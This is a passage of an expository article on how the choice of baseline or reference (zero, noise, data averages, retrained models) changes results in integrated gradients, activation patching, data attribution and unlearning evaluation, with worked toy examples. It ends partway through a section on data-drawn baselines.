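# How the choice of reference shapes findings in attribution, activation patching and unlearning

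## Why removing something from a model requires a substitute

Attribution means tracing a machine learning model's behaviour back to its sources. A source may be part of the input (which pixels led a network to label a photograph "fireboat"), part of the network (which layer supplies the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome), or part of the training data. In the related field of machine unlearning, researchers try to remove the effect of certain training data from a trained model, for instance because a person has invoked a legal right to deletion. In both fields, the evidence is a comparison between a model with the thing in question and a model without it. But a neural network cannot run with a piece missing, so researchers who remove something have to put something else in its place, and their choice of substitute affects what they find.

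The need for a comparison is older than neural networks. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with the outcome they would expect if the cause were absent. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the same reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some circumstance with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. Saying that a pixel mattered therefore means that the output differs from what it would have been with something else in the pixel's place. The reference is whatever the original is compared with, and it can be an input, a set of numbers inside the network, a dataset or an entire second model.

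### A network has no setting for "absent"

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of illness from twenty measurements, including age. The model is a function of twenty numbers, so it is undefined when given only nineteen. As Covert and colleagues put it, removing a feature is "more complicated than simply not giving the model access to ...". The first layer of a typical network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so skipping age and computing the rest is the same as setting age to zero.

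Setting a feature to zero replaces it with another value, sometimes an odd one. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits from images rescaled so that −1 meant background and 1 meant pen stroke. They removed a pixel by setting it to zero, which is mid-grey on that scale, so the "removed" pixel became a grey dot. They call zero "reasonable, although arbitrary", and acknowledge that any placeholder has to come from the range of values that real inputs take, so there is no way to tell a missing feature from one that happens to have the placeholder's value.

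The same problem occurs inside the network. Each component passes a list of numbers, its activation, to later components, which can't compute anything without a full list. Researchers can overwrite the list with zeros, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that "there is no special meaning to activations being zero".

Covert and colleagues formalize the problem. Let f be the trained model and x an input. Removing features requires a second function, F(x, S), that returns a prediction when only the features in some subset S are available. They require that F not depend on the values of the features outside S, and that it agree with f when S contains every feature. Infinitely many functions meet both conditions. The trained model determines F only when no features are missing, so someone has to choose how F behaves for every other subset.

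Covert and colleagues examined 26 explanation methods and found fourteen ways of withholding a feature. Some methods replace the feature with zeros, and others with a default such as grey. Several average the model's predictions over many substitute values, drawn either from the data as a whole or from values that are plausible given the remaining features. Blurring part of a photograph is also popular, but it fails the first condition because the blurred image still depends on the pixels it is meant to remove, and something as large as a mountain remains visible.

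One way to avoid choosing a substitute value is to train another model without the feature, as statisticians have long done. The feature is then truly absent, but the comparison is with a different model, whose weights have adapted to the absence. Covert and colleagues note that its predictions do not derive from the original model at all. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares the two procedures in networks that label each position of a sequence. In networks whose normalization layers pool statistics along the whole sequence, cutting a component out of the finished network and training without it gave effects that differed by roughly a factor of ten. The proposed explanation is that the cut also severs a path the component shares with others, so the measured effect includes both losses. Retraining therefore still requires a reference, which is now a second model instead of a substitute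 value.

### Four comparisons

Four operations carry most of the research on these questions, and each of them computes a difference between actual behaviour and reference behaviour.

**Integrated gradients** scores the features of an input. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly, and it is tempting to use the gradient at the actual input as the feature's score. Sundararajan and colleagues show why that fails. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is the whole reason the output is 1. Their remedy is to start from a reference input, the baseline, and walk in a straight line to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

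IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, the score is the distance that the feature travels, times the average gradient along the route. In practice 20 to 300 points on the line usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral. The scores obey a bookkeeping rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

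sum of all IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The features' scores therefore add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. If the baseline's output is near zero, one can read the scores as dividing up the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline that allows this reading. The reading is convenient, but it makes the baseline easy to forget.

**Activation patching** does for components what integrated gradients does for features. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with two prompts for a language model, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run), saving the activations of the latter. Then comes a third, patched run, on the Colosseum prompt again, in which the experimenter overwrites the activation of one chosen component with its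 saved value from the Louvre run. The usual yardstick is the logit difference (LD), here the model's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris". The effect of component c is

effect(c) = LD(clean run) − LD(clean run with c's activation from the corrupted run)

and the experimenter repeats the procedure for every component of interest. A large effect means that c carried something in which the two prompts differ. A component that only registers that the sentence is in English would do the same thing in both runs, and would score about zero.

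Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measure how much of the right answer this restores. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching into the clean run "noising" and patching into the corrupted run "denoising", and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B do. Corrupting A alone in a clean run switches C off, so noising finds A. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run leaves C off, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A. If either A or B is enough to make C fire, denoising finds A and noising misses it. Both experiments use the same pair of prompts and differ only in which prompt's run receives the patch.

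**Leave-one-out** scores training examples. The experimenter trains the model on the full dataset, trains it again under the same procedure without example j, and compares the two on some test input x:

LOOⱼ(x) = loss on x of the model trained without j − loss on x of the model trained on everything

A positive score means that test loss, a measure of error, rises when the model is retrained without the example, so the example was helping. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this change in test loss as the natural ground truth for data attribution. Measuring it takes a great deal of compute because each example requires a new training run, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining.

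A variant measures how training on an example changes the model's prediction for that same example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a memorization score that Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. The score is the probability that the model predicts an example's label after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. The paper illustrates it with a picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair. A model can learn to output "chair" for that picture, but hardly any model would do so without having trained on it, so the score is high. An ordinary cat with the right label would score low, because the model can learn that label from the other cats in the dataset.

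"Trained without j" is nearly unambiguous for a fixed dataset, but not when a model's own behaviour determines what data it gets next, as in much reinforcement learning. After deleting an early experience, one could keep the later ones as recorded or have the altered model collect new ones. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), disagreements in this area are usually about which counterfactual researchers mean, rather than who estimates it better.

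**The distance between an unlearned model and a comparison model** is the standard measure in machine unlearning. The data to be unlearned is the forget set, and the remainder is the retain set. The usual comparison model is one trained from the start on the retain set alone, a retain-only model. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an explicit formula. With M for the unlearned model and R for the retain-only model,

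D(M) = |FA(M) − FA(R)| + |RA(M) − RA(R)|

where FA is accuracy on the forget set and RA is accuracy on the retain set. Lower is better. One might have expected the target for FA to be zero, but Triantafillou and colleagues explain why it is not: a model that never trained on the forget set will still get some of it right, by generalizing from similar examples.

The formula weights the two accuracies equally and ignores the model's internals, as the paper acknowledges. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also compares the two models' outputs using symmetric KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. R is a single model retrained with one random seed. Another seed would yield slightly different weights, so the formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues review compares distributions of models instead.

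In unlearning, a large gap from the reference is an error, whereas in the other three operations it is the finding. Unlearning can still share its reference with data attribution. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, scores a group of training images, such as one artistic style, by comparing the full model with a model that lacks the group. It obtains the second model by unlearning, which avoids retraining. The data attribution is therefore only as good as the unlearning, and both are judged against the retain-only model, which is trained without the group.

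### One function, one input, three rankings

The effect of the reference is easiest to see in a model so simple that nothing else could cause it. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. If x₁ is hours worked and x₂ is the hourly wage, the output is a day's pay. How much of the 6 is due to each input?

The gradient of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (2, 3), x₂ rises evenly from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Feature x₁ changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Feature x₂ changes by 3 while x₁ averages 1, so x₂ also scores 3.

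With (0, 3) as the baseline, only x₁ changes along the path. Because x₂ stays at 3, x₁ gets a score of 2 × 3 = 6, and x₂ gets 0 whatever its gradient.

With the baseline (1, 1), x₁ scores 2 because it changes by 1 while x₂ averages 2, and x₂ scores 3 because it changes by 2 while x₁ averages 1.5.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
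| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | tie |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | x₁ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | x₂ |

All three computations are correct. Each set of scores adds up to the output minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires, and f is known exactly, with no noise or approximation. The first row compares the worker with somebody who has neither hours nor a wage. The second compares her with a colleague on the same wage who stayed at home, so her hours account for the whole difference in pay. The third compares her with somebody who worked one hour for a wage of one, and here her wage contributes more to the difference than her hours do. No row shows the true importance of hours, because that importance depends on the baseline.

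The ranking also depends on the baseline in a cruder method that uses no integration. This method replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records the drop in output. The drops for the two features are 6 and 6 with the baseline (0, 0), 6 and 0 with (0, 3), and 3 and 4 with (1, 1). These values differ from those found by integration, but the three rankings are the same. The baselines (0, 0) and (0, 3) both produce an output of exactly zero, so a researcher who checks only that the baseline's output is near zero would accept either one, even though they give different rankings.

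The same thing happens in real networks. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies models that estimate, from an ultrasound clip, what share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The experiment blots out the ventricle and measures how the estimate changes. Blotting it out in the two frames that carry expert annotations and blotting it out in the whole clip lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the ventricle. The paper's comment also applies to the toy example: "Neither is wrong as an experiment; they answer different questions."

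### What the methods have in common

Researchers who study input features (explainable AI), training data (data-centric AI) and model components (mechanistic interpretability) have mostly worked separately. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation is largely an accident of history, and that the three fields apply nearly the same methods to different objects. They sort several dozen methods into a table and find the same three techniques in each field. The first is perturbation, which means changing or removing something and observing the output, as when a researcher greys out pixels, leaves out a training example or patches an activation. The second is the use of gradients, and the third is linear approximation, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour.

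The case is persuasive as far as it goes, and it explains why an argument about baselines in image classifiers so often has a counterpart in the literature on language models. But the list of shared techniques leaves out the reference, and in one place the notation does too. In a table that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, integrated gradients samples points ξx, with ξ between 0 and 1. Those points lie on the line from the all-zero input to x, so the baseline is implicitly zero.

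Zhang and colleagues do raise the subject in their appendix, under the heading of consistency. They write that zero, mean and random perturbations should in theory give similar results but in practice "often yield notably different attributions". They list this alongside random seeds, sample sizes and learning rates as a source of unwanted variation. The toy example suggests that it belongs elsewhere. Larger samples reduce sampling variation, but no amount of computing will bring the scores (6, 0) and (2, 3) together. Theory probably gives no reason to expect agreement except for models that are close to linear, and even there the scores scale with each feature's distance from the baseline.

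Testing attributions also requires a reference. The most common test, which Zhang and colleagues find in all three fields, removes the items with the highest scores and checks that performance falls, so the tester must choose what to put in their place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining the baseline as a separate function that takes an input and a list of features and returns the input with those features replaced. It argues that the ranking of attribution methods on such tests is highly sensitive to that function.

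Researchers have defended five main views about how to choose the reference. Some hold that it should carry no information, like a black image, so that whatever appears in the explanation comes from the actual input. Others prefer an ordinary input, or values from ordinary data, because a network's response to something unlike anything it normally processes may reveal little about how it normally works. A third view is that the reference should depend on the question being asked, so explaining why the model answered "Rome" and not "Paris" requires a comparison with a prompt about Paris. A fourth is to use whichever substitute reduces the model's performance least, because any extra damage is caused by the substitute. Finally, many hold that the proper reference for studying the effect of training data is a model trained without that data. These views conflict less than the list suggests,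 since many researchers hold different ones for different methods. The same person may explain an image classifier with a black baseline, patch a language model with a contrasting prompt, and judge an unlearned model against a retrained one.

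## The view that the reference should carry no information

The oldest advice on baselines for integrated gradients is to start from an input that carries no information. Sundararajan and colleagues base this advice on the idea that blaming a cause means comparing with its absence. They propose representing that absence with an input on which the network's prediction is neutral, and they think most networks have an obvious one. For object recognition, it is a black image, which shows no object and gets a score near zero.

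This view is appealing because an informative baseline can affect what the heat map highlights. If the baseline for a photograph of a fireboat were a photograph of a dog, some pixels would score highly because the boat's hull is there and others because the dog's ear is gone, and the heat map would mix the two. A black image contains no objects, so whatever the map highlights should come from the photograph of the boat.

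A baseline can have a near-zero output and still carry information. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". An explanation that used this image as its baseline could contain traces of the microscope and of the alteration. They therefore also require the baseline to "convey a complete absence of signal". A black image and random noise both meet this condition, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network). No real word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words, so zero is the limit of unimportance.

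A baseline's output is easy to check, but absence of signal is harder because the paper gives examples of it and no formula. Most of the later disagreement is about this second condition.

### What the axioms fix

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of confused a bad attribution method with a misbehaving model or with unnatural test images. They use six:

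- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output on every possible input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
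- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a) wherever the function has flattened out. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two rival methods of the time, violate implementation invariance. A theorem from economics then leaves only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of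 methods.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are an alternative to integrated gradients. They are computed by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time and averaging the effects over every possible order. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

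The axioms constrain the scores once someone has chosen a baseline, but they don't select the baseline. The three baselines for hours and wages in the previous section satisfy all six axioms but give three different rankings. The axioms leave this choice open because they come from the study of cost sharing, where the function is the cost of a project and the features are the amounts that the participants demand. A household that demands no water is absent from the water bill, so economists could set the benchmark at zero without further argument. That reasoning doesn't carry over to images, because a pixel with the value zero is black, not absent.

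### Features that match the baseline

The hourly wage in the previous section scored zero when its baseline value equalled its actual value. The main objection to empty baselines is that every feature whose value matches the baseline scores zero, however strongly the model depends on it. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit and dark pixels get little. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.1 is a tenth as far from the baseline as a white pixel, so for the same average gradient it gets a tenth of the score.

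*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect in Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the attribution map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Choosing another colour moves the problem to the pixels of that colour. The paper also gives a medical example, in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient has a reading of 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk, although such a reading would be fatal.

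Defenders can reply that a baseline is meant to work this way. If black means "nothing here", a method that credited black pixels would credit something missing, and Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is central to the definition. Other baselines can give credit to something missing. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes a case from income data in which the baseline values of a method called SAGE gave a large positive score to a capital gain of zero, as though having no capital gain were a reason to predict an income above $50,000. The defenders' reply works for capital gains, where zero does mean that something is missing, but it fails for the whale because the black skin is part of the animal.

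Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives, each of which embodies a different idea of what it is for a pixel to be missing.

| Baseline | How to make it | What it assumes about a missing pixel | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Paint the whole image one colour | It has that colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel as far from its actual value as the valid range allows | It is as different as possible | The result contains much of the original image |
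| Blurred | Smooth the image | It has lost its fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the valid range | It could have any value, whatever its neighbours are | Some pixels match the baseline by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to each pixel | Its value lies somewhere around the actual one | Some pixels match by chance |

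The maximum-distance baseline was designed to answer the objection and does so, but it gives up the original idea that the reference should carry no information. It turns a bright object on a dark background into a dark object on a bright background, with the outline intact. Chance matches in the noise baselines are easier to deal with, because one can average over many draws.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by scoring the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing the top-scoring pixels with an average or blurred value, and measuring how fast the score for the right class fell. Uniform noise did better than most baselines, as did baselines drawn from the training photographs. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that the test partly favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same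 way it does. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, and all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than random scores. They declined to name a best baseline, and these results support that decision.

### Zero in a table of data

Black can plausibly stand for "nothing" in a photograph, but zero in a table often has its own meaning. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) give the example of a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Because 0 is one of the categories, they conclude that a zero baseline would make the attributions meaningless.

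Physical measurements raise the same difficulty. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) studies particle collisions, where some quantities can never be zero and an angle of zero is a specific direction. Averaging over ordinary background collisions gave better feature rankings. In weather models, an atmosphere with no temperature or pressure would not be a neutral reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls a "null" state ambiguous for models of the weather and similar systems, and lists the average for the time of year, a reference forecast and another run of the same forecast as candidates.

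Haug and colleagues tested how much the choice matters on five data sets: motion-sensor readings of people doing six activities, credit card transactions, crime in American communities, spam emails, and defendant records from COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending. They combined four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, with six baselines: a constant, maximum distance, blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and an expectation over a sample of the training data. For each combination, they replaced the top-scoring features with random noise and recorded the fall in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that still works when one class is rare. They used a neural network with a single hidden layer because deeper networks tend to dampen noise in the input, which would have made the comparison less clear.

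No baseline was best in every case. The constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines were often competitive, while maximum distance and uniform noise often barely beat a random control, if at all. Uniform noise had been among the better choices for photographs, so a ranking from one kind of data does not carry over to another. Haug and colleagues suspect that uniform noise produces rows unlike any in the real data. The constant baseline may have done fairly well partly because they rescaled every continuous column to a mean of zero, which made zero the average value. Blurring a table is also odd because its columns have no natural neighbours, so they had to shuffle the columns 1,000 times and average the results.

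### Empty to a person, informative to a model

Most of these baselines look empty to people, but a network may not treat them as empty. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) distinguishes inputs that are uninformative for people, for the data and for the model. It gives the example of a classifier that labels images as black or white, for which a black image is conclusive evidence of the "black" class.

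An experiment that Sturmfels and colleagues ran for another purpose provides a less artificial example. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the label, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network learned to rely heavily on the corner. To a person, the black corner of a 0 looks like more empty background, but for the network it marks the image as a 0. A black baseline would give those corner pixels a score of zero on every image of a 0, and could give them a nonzero score only on the other nine digits.

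Conversely, a detailed input can leave a model's prediction neutral. A photograph of an ordinary house is full of detail, but if a pricing model values the house at exactly the average price, its output does not indicate that the house is cheap or expensive. Looking empty and leaving the prediction neutral are separate properties because a network's response depends on the distinctions it learned in training, which need not match a person's sense of foreground and background.

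Tan therefore defines emptiness by the model's output. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model assigns to its n classes, the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

is highest when all the classes are equally likely. The maximum entropy baseline is the input with the highest entropy, which one can search for by starting from any input and adjusting it step by step to increase H. One search per model is enough. On small artificial tables where he knew which features mattered, Tan tried every baseline in the valid range and found that the most accurate explanations came from baselines close to the entropy maximum. On handwritten digits he found that this maximum lay near zero for some networks and well away from it for others. That would explain why a zero baseline so often works, and why it sometimes doesn't.

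His larger comparison gives mixed results. The scores below are averages, and higher is better. "One shade" restricts the baseline to the same value for every pixel.

| Network and data | Zero | Gaussian noise | Maximum entropy, one shade | Maximum entropy, free pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
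| ResNet18, small colour photographs | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.390 | 0.445 |

The new baseline clearly leads only in the first row. The test also favored this baseline, because it replaced pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline and measured the change in entropy. A deeper worry is that an input found by climbing the model's gradients could still contain plenty of signal. Like the doctored microscope, it is built to produce a neutral output, and the definition requires nothing more. Output entropy can be just as high when the input contains strong evidence on both sides as when it contains none.

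*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) keeps Tan's definition of neutrality but drops the fixed baseline. The method starts from the actual image and gradually changes it so that the prediction moves towards equal probability for every class, along the shortest path in a standard geometry for probabilities. It sums the gradients along the way, and each image gets its own reference. On six image classifiers, the method improved most clearly on one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others. The scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the original image and the image the procedure reaches, whose prediction may still not be uniform.

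### Which prediction is neutral?

Equal probabilities don't always represent ignorance. Suppose a model flags fraudulent payments, and one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. A prediction of 50 percent has maximum entropy, but any bank would treat it as an alarm. Somebody who knew nothing about a particular payment would estimate a 0.1 percent chance of fraud. If the bank investigates every payment above 5 percent, it may be more interesting to compare a payment with one at that threshold. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) uses the threshold, so its baseline depends on how people use the model.

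*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the base rate as the neutral prediction f₀. This is the average outcome for a model that predicts a quantity, and the overall class frequencies for a classifier. The average input is unsuitable as a baseline because its prediction may not be neutral. In the paper's example, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is 1.

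A second difficulty is that many inputs share the neutral prediction, f₀. A large house in a cheap district and a small one in an expensive district may both get the average price. If we are explaining the price of a large house in an expensive district, the first baseline assigns the credit to location and the second assigns it to size. To avoid picking one baseline, Hentschel gives each training example a weight that shrinks as its prediction moves away from f₀, and adjusts the weights until the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀. He then runs integrated gradients from the examples that carry the weight and averages the scores. All his references are real inputs, so the worry about doctored images doesn't apply.

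He tested the method on 540 small images of digits. When he averaged each pixel's importance over all the images, the results with a black baseline had a correlation of about 0.75 with those of his method, compared with 0.99 for a baseline made from the average image. On a single image, the black baseline typically shared two or three of the five most important pixels with his method. Realistic baselines also differed from one another, though less. The average image agreed with his method on the most important pixel in only 59 percent of cases. For a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the overall rankings of features were nearly identical across realistic baselines, but the top feature for an individual house differed in 17 to 20 percent of cases. The choice among realistic baselines therefore probably matters little for explaining what drives prices in general, but it can change the explanation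 of a single valuation.

These figures measure distance from Hentschel's own method, so they can't show that the black image is wrong, and he doesn't quite say that it is. In his view, someone who uses it is asking a different question, which is how the prediction changes relative to the absence of any image signal. Sundararajan and colleagues set out to ask something close to this.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in words hidden behind a special mask symbol. The model sees this symbol constantly in training and learns to treat it as "no information at this position". Using the mask as the baseline also largely removes the matching problem, since no actual word has the mask's embedding. Models that predict the next word have no such symbol, and according to the paper, they never learned to treat zero embeddings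 or padding as absence. This directly challenges Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation to use the zero embedding for text.

### A healthy version of the same scan

In medicine, the disease itself may be the absence of something normal. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. In some disorders the normal waves of pressure are absent, so low readings indicate illness. A baseline of zeros matches those readings, so the attribution score vanishes where it should be largest.

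In one paper, a baseline must give a near-neutral output for the disease, look like a real scan, and be close to the patient's own scan. A healthy version of the same scan would meet all three requirements, but nobody has one, so the paper presents two ways to generate it. One method compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and expands it back into a scan. The other adds noise to the scan and removes it with a diffusion model that steers the result towards healthy images, without using the classifier. The paper also proves that a perfect healthy version, identical to the scan outside the diseased features, would assign all the attribution to those features, and that the possible error grows with the distance between the generated version and the perfect one.

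Experts had outlined the diseased region in each test image, which allowed the team to measure what share of the attribution fell outside it.

| Type of scan | Zero baseline | Best generated healthy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Manometry | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Brain MRI | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The improvement is consistent and came from changing only the baseline, but it is modest, since most of the attribution still lies outside the outlined region in every row. More importantly, the outline marks where the disease is, and the classifier may be relying on something else. Geiger and colleagues took the zero-baseline maps, erased everything outside the outlines, and removed the remaining pixels in order of importance. This did not produce the rapid fall in confidence expected if the classifier used those pixels. They could not tell whether it used other parts of the image or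 whether the altered images had disrupted its predictions.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has learned to rely on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. If the baseline is a generated healthy version of the scan that keeps the marker, the marker scores zero because it is the same in both images. The attribution map then looks medically convincing because it omits the shortcut. That may satisfy a doctor who wants to see where the disease is, but a safety reviewer looking for shortcuts would do better with a baseline that removes the marker.

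### Auditing a protected attribute

The matching problem is most serious when a score of zero would count as a clean bill of health. Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether a model of reoffending relies on a defendant's ethnic group, and that the model is

risk = 0.05 × prior convictions + 0.3 × group

where group is 1 for a minority that makes up a tenth of the defendants and 0 for everyone else. The average defendant has two prior convictions. With a baseline of zeros, group gets a score of 0.3 for each member of the minority and exactly 0 for the other nine tenths. A majority defendant who asks for an explanation will learn that group played no part, although the same person's risk would have been 0.3 higher with the other code.

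The auditor's colleague could store the same information with 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, and rewrite the model so that every prediction stays the same.

| Code for group | Output at the zero baseline | Score of group, majority | Score of group, minority | Average size of score, group | Average size of score, convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
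| Majority = 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Prior convictions appear to matter three times as much as group under the first code, but group appears to matter nearly three times as much as convictions under the second. The axioms do not prevent this reversal. Sensitivity (a) applies only to a feature on which the input and the baseline differ, and implementation invariance concerns two networks with the same inputs, whereas recoding changes the inputs. The recommended check for a near-zero output makes the problem worse, because it favours the first code, under which nine defendants in ten get a score of zero for group.

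Hentschel's repair removes the dependence on the code, but majority defendants would still get a score of zero for group. The average risk in this population is 0.13, and no member of the minority has a risk below 0.3, so the references near the neutral prediction would all be majority defendants with two or three convictions. The more the model relies on group, the more completely the neutral set excludes the minority.

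A simpler comparison works here. For each defendant, the auditor can use their own record with only the group entry changed as the baseline. By completeness, the score of group then equals the whole difference in risk, which is 0.3 in size for everybody under either code. This comparison would still miss a model that infers group from another column, such as a postcode. The baseline is also no longer empty in any sense, since it contains everything in the defendant's record except the entry under audit.

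## The view that the reference should be an ordinary input

An all-black photograph is unlike almost anything in an image classifier's training data. Training fits the model's outputs to that data and does little to constrain its outputs on other kinds of input. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If a researcher explains this classifier's label for a photograph of a dog by blacking out pixels, the explanation will partly reflect this quirk. Many researchers therefore prefer to draw their references from real data, since they want to explain how the model behaves on that kind of input.

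### Averaging over real examples

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, applied this idea to integrated gradients. Their method, expected gradients, uses many baselines, each of them a real example, and averages the scores:

EGᵢ(x) = average of IGᵢ(x) over baselines x′ drawn from the data

Computing a full integral for every baseline would be slow, so the method averages over baselines and path points together. Each step draws one random training example x′ and one random point on the line from x′ to x, then multiplies the gradient at that point by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The mean of these products approaches the score as the number of draws grows. The scores add up to the model's output at x minus its average output over the data, so they explain why this prediction differs from a typical one.

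The black skin of the killer whale now gets credit, because most photographs have some other colour in the same place. But the matching problem can remain for features with average values. For example, the worker with two hours at a wage of 3 can again be compared with two colleagues, who both have a wage of 1 and work one hour and three hours. Her hours score 2 against the first colleague and −2 against the second, for an average of 0, while her wage scores 3 and 5, for an average of 4. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see nothing wrong with this kind of result, since a value equal to the average can't explain a deviation from the average.

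On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks, usually by a few percent. On one typical benchmark, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. All the benchmarks replace features with average, resampled or imputed values, which may favour expected gradients because its baselines come from the same data.

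Expected gradients uses ordinary inputs as references, but it computes gradients at points between the reference and the input, which are not ordinary inputs. The midpoint between a photo of a whale and a photo of a goldfinch, for example, is the two photos overlaid. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges this problem and reports that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients before its scores stabilize.

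### Two ways to fill a gap from the data

Methods that remove features, such as Shapley values, do not interpolate between baseline and input, but they can also create unrealistic inputs. Suppose a census record describes a man who has never married, and a researcher removes his household relationship by substituting a random person's entry. The substitute may be "husband", as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out, and although both entries are ordinary, nobody has that combination.

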